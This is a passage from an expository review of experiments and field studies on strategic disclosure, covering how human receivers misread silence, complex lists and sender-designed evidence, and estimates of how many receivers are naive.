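Requiring precise language helped naive receivers, as it should, cutting their average error by 0.25 points on a scale from 0 to 5. The average error of sophisticated receivers rose by 0.14, which could be chance. Across all receivers, error fell by only 0.06, which was not statistically significant. The overall reduction becomes significant, at 0.16, when counting only the rounds in which senders followed the predicted strategy, but Deversi and colleagues chose this restriction after seeing the data. They attribute much of the weak overall result to 12 rounds in which a sender with the best possible type said nothing. Eleven of these occurred under precise language, and the receivers naturally guessed far too low.

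A sender who has to disclose everything can still make the disclosure hard to read. In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) required senders to reveal a number from 1 to 10, but let them present it as a sum of up to 20 numbers. Receivers had 60 seconds to guess the total. The 294 participants switched roles and got feedback in all 30 rounds.

Senders used long lists to hide bad news. More than 72% of senders with a 1 or a 2 chose a list of at least 15 numbers, while more than 72% of those with a 9 or a 10 chose five or fewer. This misled receivers, who overestimated a 1 by 1.2 on average and a 2 by 0.9.

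Most receivers nevertheless knew that a long list was a bad sign. When Jin and colleagues asked about lists of 16 to 20 numbers, people said the totals averaged 2.5, below the true average of 3.6. Only 12.6% overestimated the average. But the same people had guessed 4.2 on average when they faced such lists in the game.

Overconfidence helps to explain the contradiction. A receiver who hurriedly adds a long list of numbers and gets 7 should suspect an error, since few senders with a 7 would use a long list. If he trusts his arithmetic, he guesses 7 anyway. About a third of participants overestimated their score on an adding test, and these people guessed higher in the game. In Jin and colleagues' structural estimates, naivety reproduced the overestimates of middling numbers only when combined with overconfidence. Receivers can therefore know what silence or complexity implies and still fail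 to act on it.

Benjamin Enke's *What You See Is All There Is* (2020) tests whether people make the same mistake as a buyer who treats the better of two reviews as a random one. Participants had to estimate an average, but they saw mainly the evidence that agreed with their first impression. A substantial fraction averaged only the numbers they saw. Further treatments suggested that many of these participants never thought of the missing numbers, and that harder calculations made the mistake more common.

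### Do people understand an experiment that the sender designs?

When a sender commits to an experiment, the receiver no longer has to guess her strategy. Fréchette and colleagues tested their model on 384 students in New York. A ball was red with probability 1/3 and otherwise blue. The receiver earned $2 for naming its colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 if the receiver said "red". The sender announced a reporting rule, which she could secretly revise after seeing the ball. Both players knew the probability that the announced rule would apply rather than her revision, which was 20%, 80% or 100%.

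The table shows how much information the senders conveyed, measured by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guesses of a hypothetical receiver who updates perfectly.

| Probability that the announced rule applies | Sender may lie: predicted / observed | Sender may only conceal: predicted / observed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 / 0.00 | 1 / 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 / 0.32 | 0.57 / 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.50 / 0.34 | 0.50 / 0.77 |

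As predicted, commitment made senders who could lie more informative and senders who could only conceal less so, but the sizes of these effects matched the predictions less well. The last row is the prosecutor's problem with slightly different numbers. In theory its two correlations should be equal, but senders who could only conceal revealed far more than those who could lie. Fréchette and colleagues attribute this mainly to "commitment blindness", meaning that some senders chose a rule as if it did not bind them. As a result, those who could lie planned to lie too much, and those who could only conceal planned to reveal too much.

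Receivers did not take announced rules at face value. When the rule was fully binding, they said "red" much more often after a message that the rule made reliable. When the rule had only a 20% chance of applying, they largely ignored it. They understood that the sender would probably break her rule if she could, at least when the instructions said explicitly that she could.

Receivers still updated imperfectly. Most had a personal threshold and said "red" when the correct posterior was above it. With a binding rule and a sender who could lie, receivers' errors reduced the correlation from 0.34 to 0.22. These errors also change which experiment is best for the sender. The prosecutor's ideal evidence leaves the judge's belief at exactly 50%, but that doesn't persuade many real receivers. Fréchette and colleagues calculate that senders would have earned more with somewhat stronger evidence,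 as de Clippel and Zhang's theory predicts for a sender who is unsure how receivers read results.

### Errors about the sender and errors in probability

A receiver whose belief falls too little after silence may fail to see that senders hide bad news, as a cursed receiver does. Or he may see this but respond too weakly to evidence of any kind. Both errors can produce the same belief, because in each case the belief is a weighted average of the prior and the correct posterior.

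Geng and Guan, in *Disentangling Probabilistic and Strategic Errors*, separate the two kinds of error by asking receivers for their beliefs three times: at the start, after they see which test the sender has chosen, and after they see the result. They use the last step to estimate how a receiver weighs evidence of known accuracy, then use that estimate to work out what the receiver had inferred from the sender's choice of test.

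In one of their settings, the sender sets the probability of a good state between 20% and 60% and chooses a test that is right either always or 75% of the time. The receiver sees her choice of test but not the probability. He should accept if he thinks the chance of a good state is at least 4/9, or about 44%. In equilibrium, a sender who picks the weaker test has set the probability at 20%. Three receivers might respond to a favourable result from that test as follows:

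- One who makes no mistake starts from 20%, reaches 43% and refuses.
- One who infers nothing from the choice of test starts from about 40%, the average that senders actually chose. He reaches 67% and accepts.
- One who understands the choice starts from 20% but weighs the numbers badly. If he raises the prior odds to the power 0.45 and the strength of the evidence to the power 0.7, he reaches 54% and also accepts.

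An observer could tell the second receiver from the third by their beliefs before the result, 40% and 20%, but not by their decisions alone.

Both errors were common among the roughly 220 receivers. Across the four settings, the estimated power on the odds before the result was between 0.17 and 0.47, and the power on the evidence was between 0.60 and 0.88. Both would be 1 if receivers updated correctly. Geng and Guan describe the two errors as comparable in size, but they use a loose standard, which is that neither error has more than ten times the effect of the other. Between 79% and 89% of receivers met it. For most receivers, the error about the sender was larger.

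People who misjudged the sender were hardly more likely than others to misjudge probabilities. People who had taken a statistics course made smaller probability errors but were no less naive about the sender. Guan concludes in *The Errors behind Being Persuaded* that a good theory must include both errors but can largely leave out their interaction.

This distinction determines which of the earlier models applies. If people mainly misjudge the sender, then publishing her rule and making it binding should solve the problem, and cursed equilibrium is the right model for markets where she keeps her rule secret. If they mainly misjudge probabilities, the mistake persists even under full commitment, and de Clippel and Zhang's models are more useful. The two errors can also have opposite effects on welfare. Ignoring silence usually helps a sender with something to hide, while responding weakly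 to evidence can force a sender to provide better evidence.

When senders stay silent, receivers' error seems to come mostly from their beliefs about senders. Montero and Sheth asked receivers how often they thought senders reported each number, then calculated the average hidden number those beliefs implied. In the plain version, the true average was 1.96, the average implied by receivers' beliefs was 2.19, and receivers actually guessed 2.26. About three-quarters of the error therefore came from these beliefs, and the rest from how receivers used them. Their main mistake was to underestimate how often senders with middling and high numbers reported them.

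### Evidence from markets, and other reasons for silence

Real sellers behave much like senders in the laboratory. Alan Mathios studied salad dressings in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (2000). According to Montero and Sheth's summary, producers almost always disclosed the fat content when it was low, but did so about 60% of the time when it was medium and about 9% of the time when it was high. The last two figures are close to the rates at which senders in Montero and Sheth's experiment reported a 3 and a 1.

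But this pattern does not prove that shoppers are naive. Suppose that quality is uniform between 0 and 1, that all buyers are sophisticated, and that disclosure costs the seller 1/6. If all sellers below quality r stay silent, a seller of quality r gets r − 1/6 by disclosing and r/2 by staying silent. These are equal at r = 1/3, so every seller below 1/3 stays silent. The same sellers stayed silent in the earlier model, where disclosure was free and half the audience was naive. But when disclosure is costly, buyers correctly expect a silent product to have a quality of 1/6, while buyers in the earlier model expect 1/3 on average.

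Jin and colleagues review several other explanations from the theoretical literature:

- Buyers may already know enough about quality, so disclosure adds little.
- A firm may avoid testing its product, so that nobody can later demand the results.
- Firms may leave differences in quality unclear because buyers who see them clearly make competition harsher.
- A very good firm may stay silent to set itself apart from average firms that are eager to prove themselves.
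- A firm with good news today may hide it to avoid having to explain its silence when the news is bad.
- A drug company may say nothing about health risks because it fears lawsuits.

Sellers can also make mistakes. In an experiment on job applicants by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2015), cited by Jin and colleagues, a computer played the employer, so the employer could not be naive. Disclosure was still incomplete, which Deversi and colleagues attribute to the applicants' limited reasoning.

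Field data are better evidence of naivety when they show how buyers respond to silence. *To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) examines this in cinema. Distributors sometimes refuse to show a film to critics before it opens, and they tend to do this with weaker films. According to Jin and colleagues, the data suggest that audiences do not fully infer that such films are weaker. A cost of disclosure could explain why distributors avoid critics, but not why audiences overestimate the films. Some filmgoers may not notice that reviews are missing. The distributor still profits from them, but they are inattentive rather than naive, so the evidence is less direct than in a laboratory.

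### How many receivers are naive, and do they learn?

The studies of silence can be put on one scale. If a share α of receivers keeps the prior average and the rest guess correctly, then

α = (average guess − true average) / (prior average − true average).

The next table applies this formula to the published averages. This rough calculation does not appear in the studies. For vague messages, it uses positions within the range the message left open.

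| Experiment | True average | Average guess | Prior average | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, no feedback, either role rule | 1.73 / 1.80 | 2.24 / 2.28 | 3 | 40% |
| The same, with numbers from 1 to 10 | 2.62 | 3.42 | 5.5 | 28% |
| The same, with feedback, first 15 rounds | 1.90 | 2.19 | 3 | 27% |
| The same, with feedback, last 15 rounds | 1.46 | 1.50 | 3 | 2% |
| Montero and Sheth, plain version | 1.96 | 2.26 | 3 | 29% |
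| The same, with chat | 1.96 | 2.23 | 3 | 26% |
| The same, restaurant version | 1.82 | 2.19 | 3 | 31% |
| Deversi and colleagues, silence | 1.25 | 1.65 | 2.5 | 32% |
| The same, vague messages | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 32% |

The figures for people who have had little feedback are fairly consistent, ranging from about a quarter to two-fifths. They probably overstate naivety a little, because random guesses also average out near the prior. If 11% of guesses are random, as Jin and colleagues estimated for one group, the 40% in the first row falls to about a third. Their own estimate for that group is much less precise, ranging from 4% to 59%, because guesses in steps of one half are compatible with a wide range of beliefs.

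A mixture of fully naive and fully sophisticated people would produce the same averages as a population in which everyone is partly cursed. The evidence on individuals favours the mixture. Deversi and colleagues found two separate peaks in the guesses, and most of the individual estimates by Jin and colleagues were close to either full naivety or none. The difference matters when receivers face a yes-or-no choice, because a mixed audience then behaves differently from one in which everyone is partly cursed.

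The share of naive people varies more across different kinds of task. Only 12.6% of people in the complexity experiment held naive beliefs about long lists, but overconfidence led others to make a similar mistake. In Geng and Guan's estimates, people were clearly more naive when the sender also controlled the probability of the good state, by 0.16 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although Guan describes strategic errors as stable across settings. An α that fits one market is therefore a poor guide to another where senders hide information in a different way.

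People can learn to correct for selection, but the learning can be incomplete and may not carry over to new settings. With feedback, naivety about silence almost vanished within 45 rounds. In the experiment by Deversi and colleagues, it declined over 15 rounds but did not disappear. In the complexity experiment, receivers lost about 18% of their best possible earnings on longer lists in the first ten rounds and still lost about 13% in the last ten. Jin and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and Schipper in which people who had learned to play with one set of numbers had trouble when the set changed.

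Some older experiments reached full disclosure. Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989) let several buyers bid for an item whose quality the seller could reveal. After enough repetitions, the prices and quality of undisclosed items unravelled towards the lowest level. Jin and colleagues point out that other biases can affect auction results, so the experiment doesn't show that each buyer had become sceptical.

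They expect voluntary disclosure to work best where buyers soon discover what the seller left out, and buy again. Someone who buys cereal learns whether it is crunchy as soon as they eat it. But diners at a restaurant with no hygiene grade in its window rarely find out how clean the kitchen was, and people buy houses and cars too seldom to get much practice. Most of the experiments that found lasting naivety also withheld feedback.
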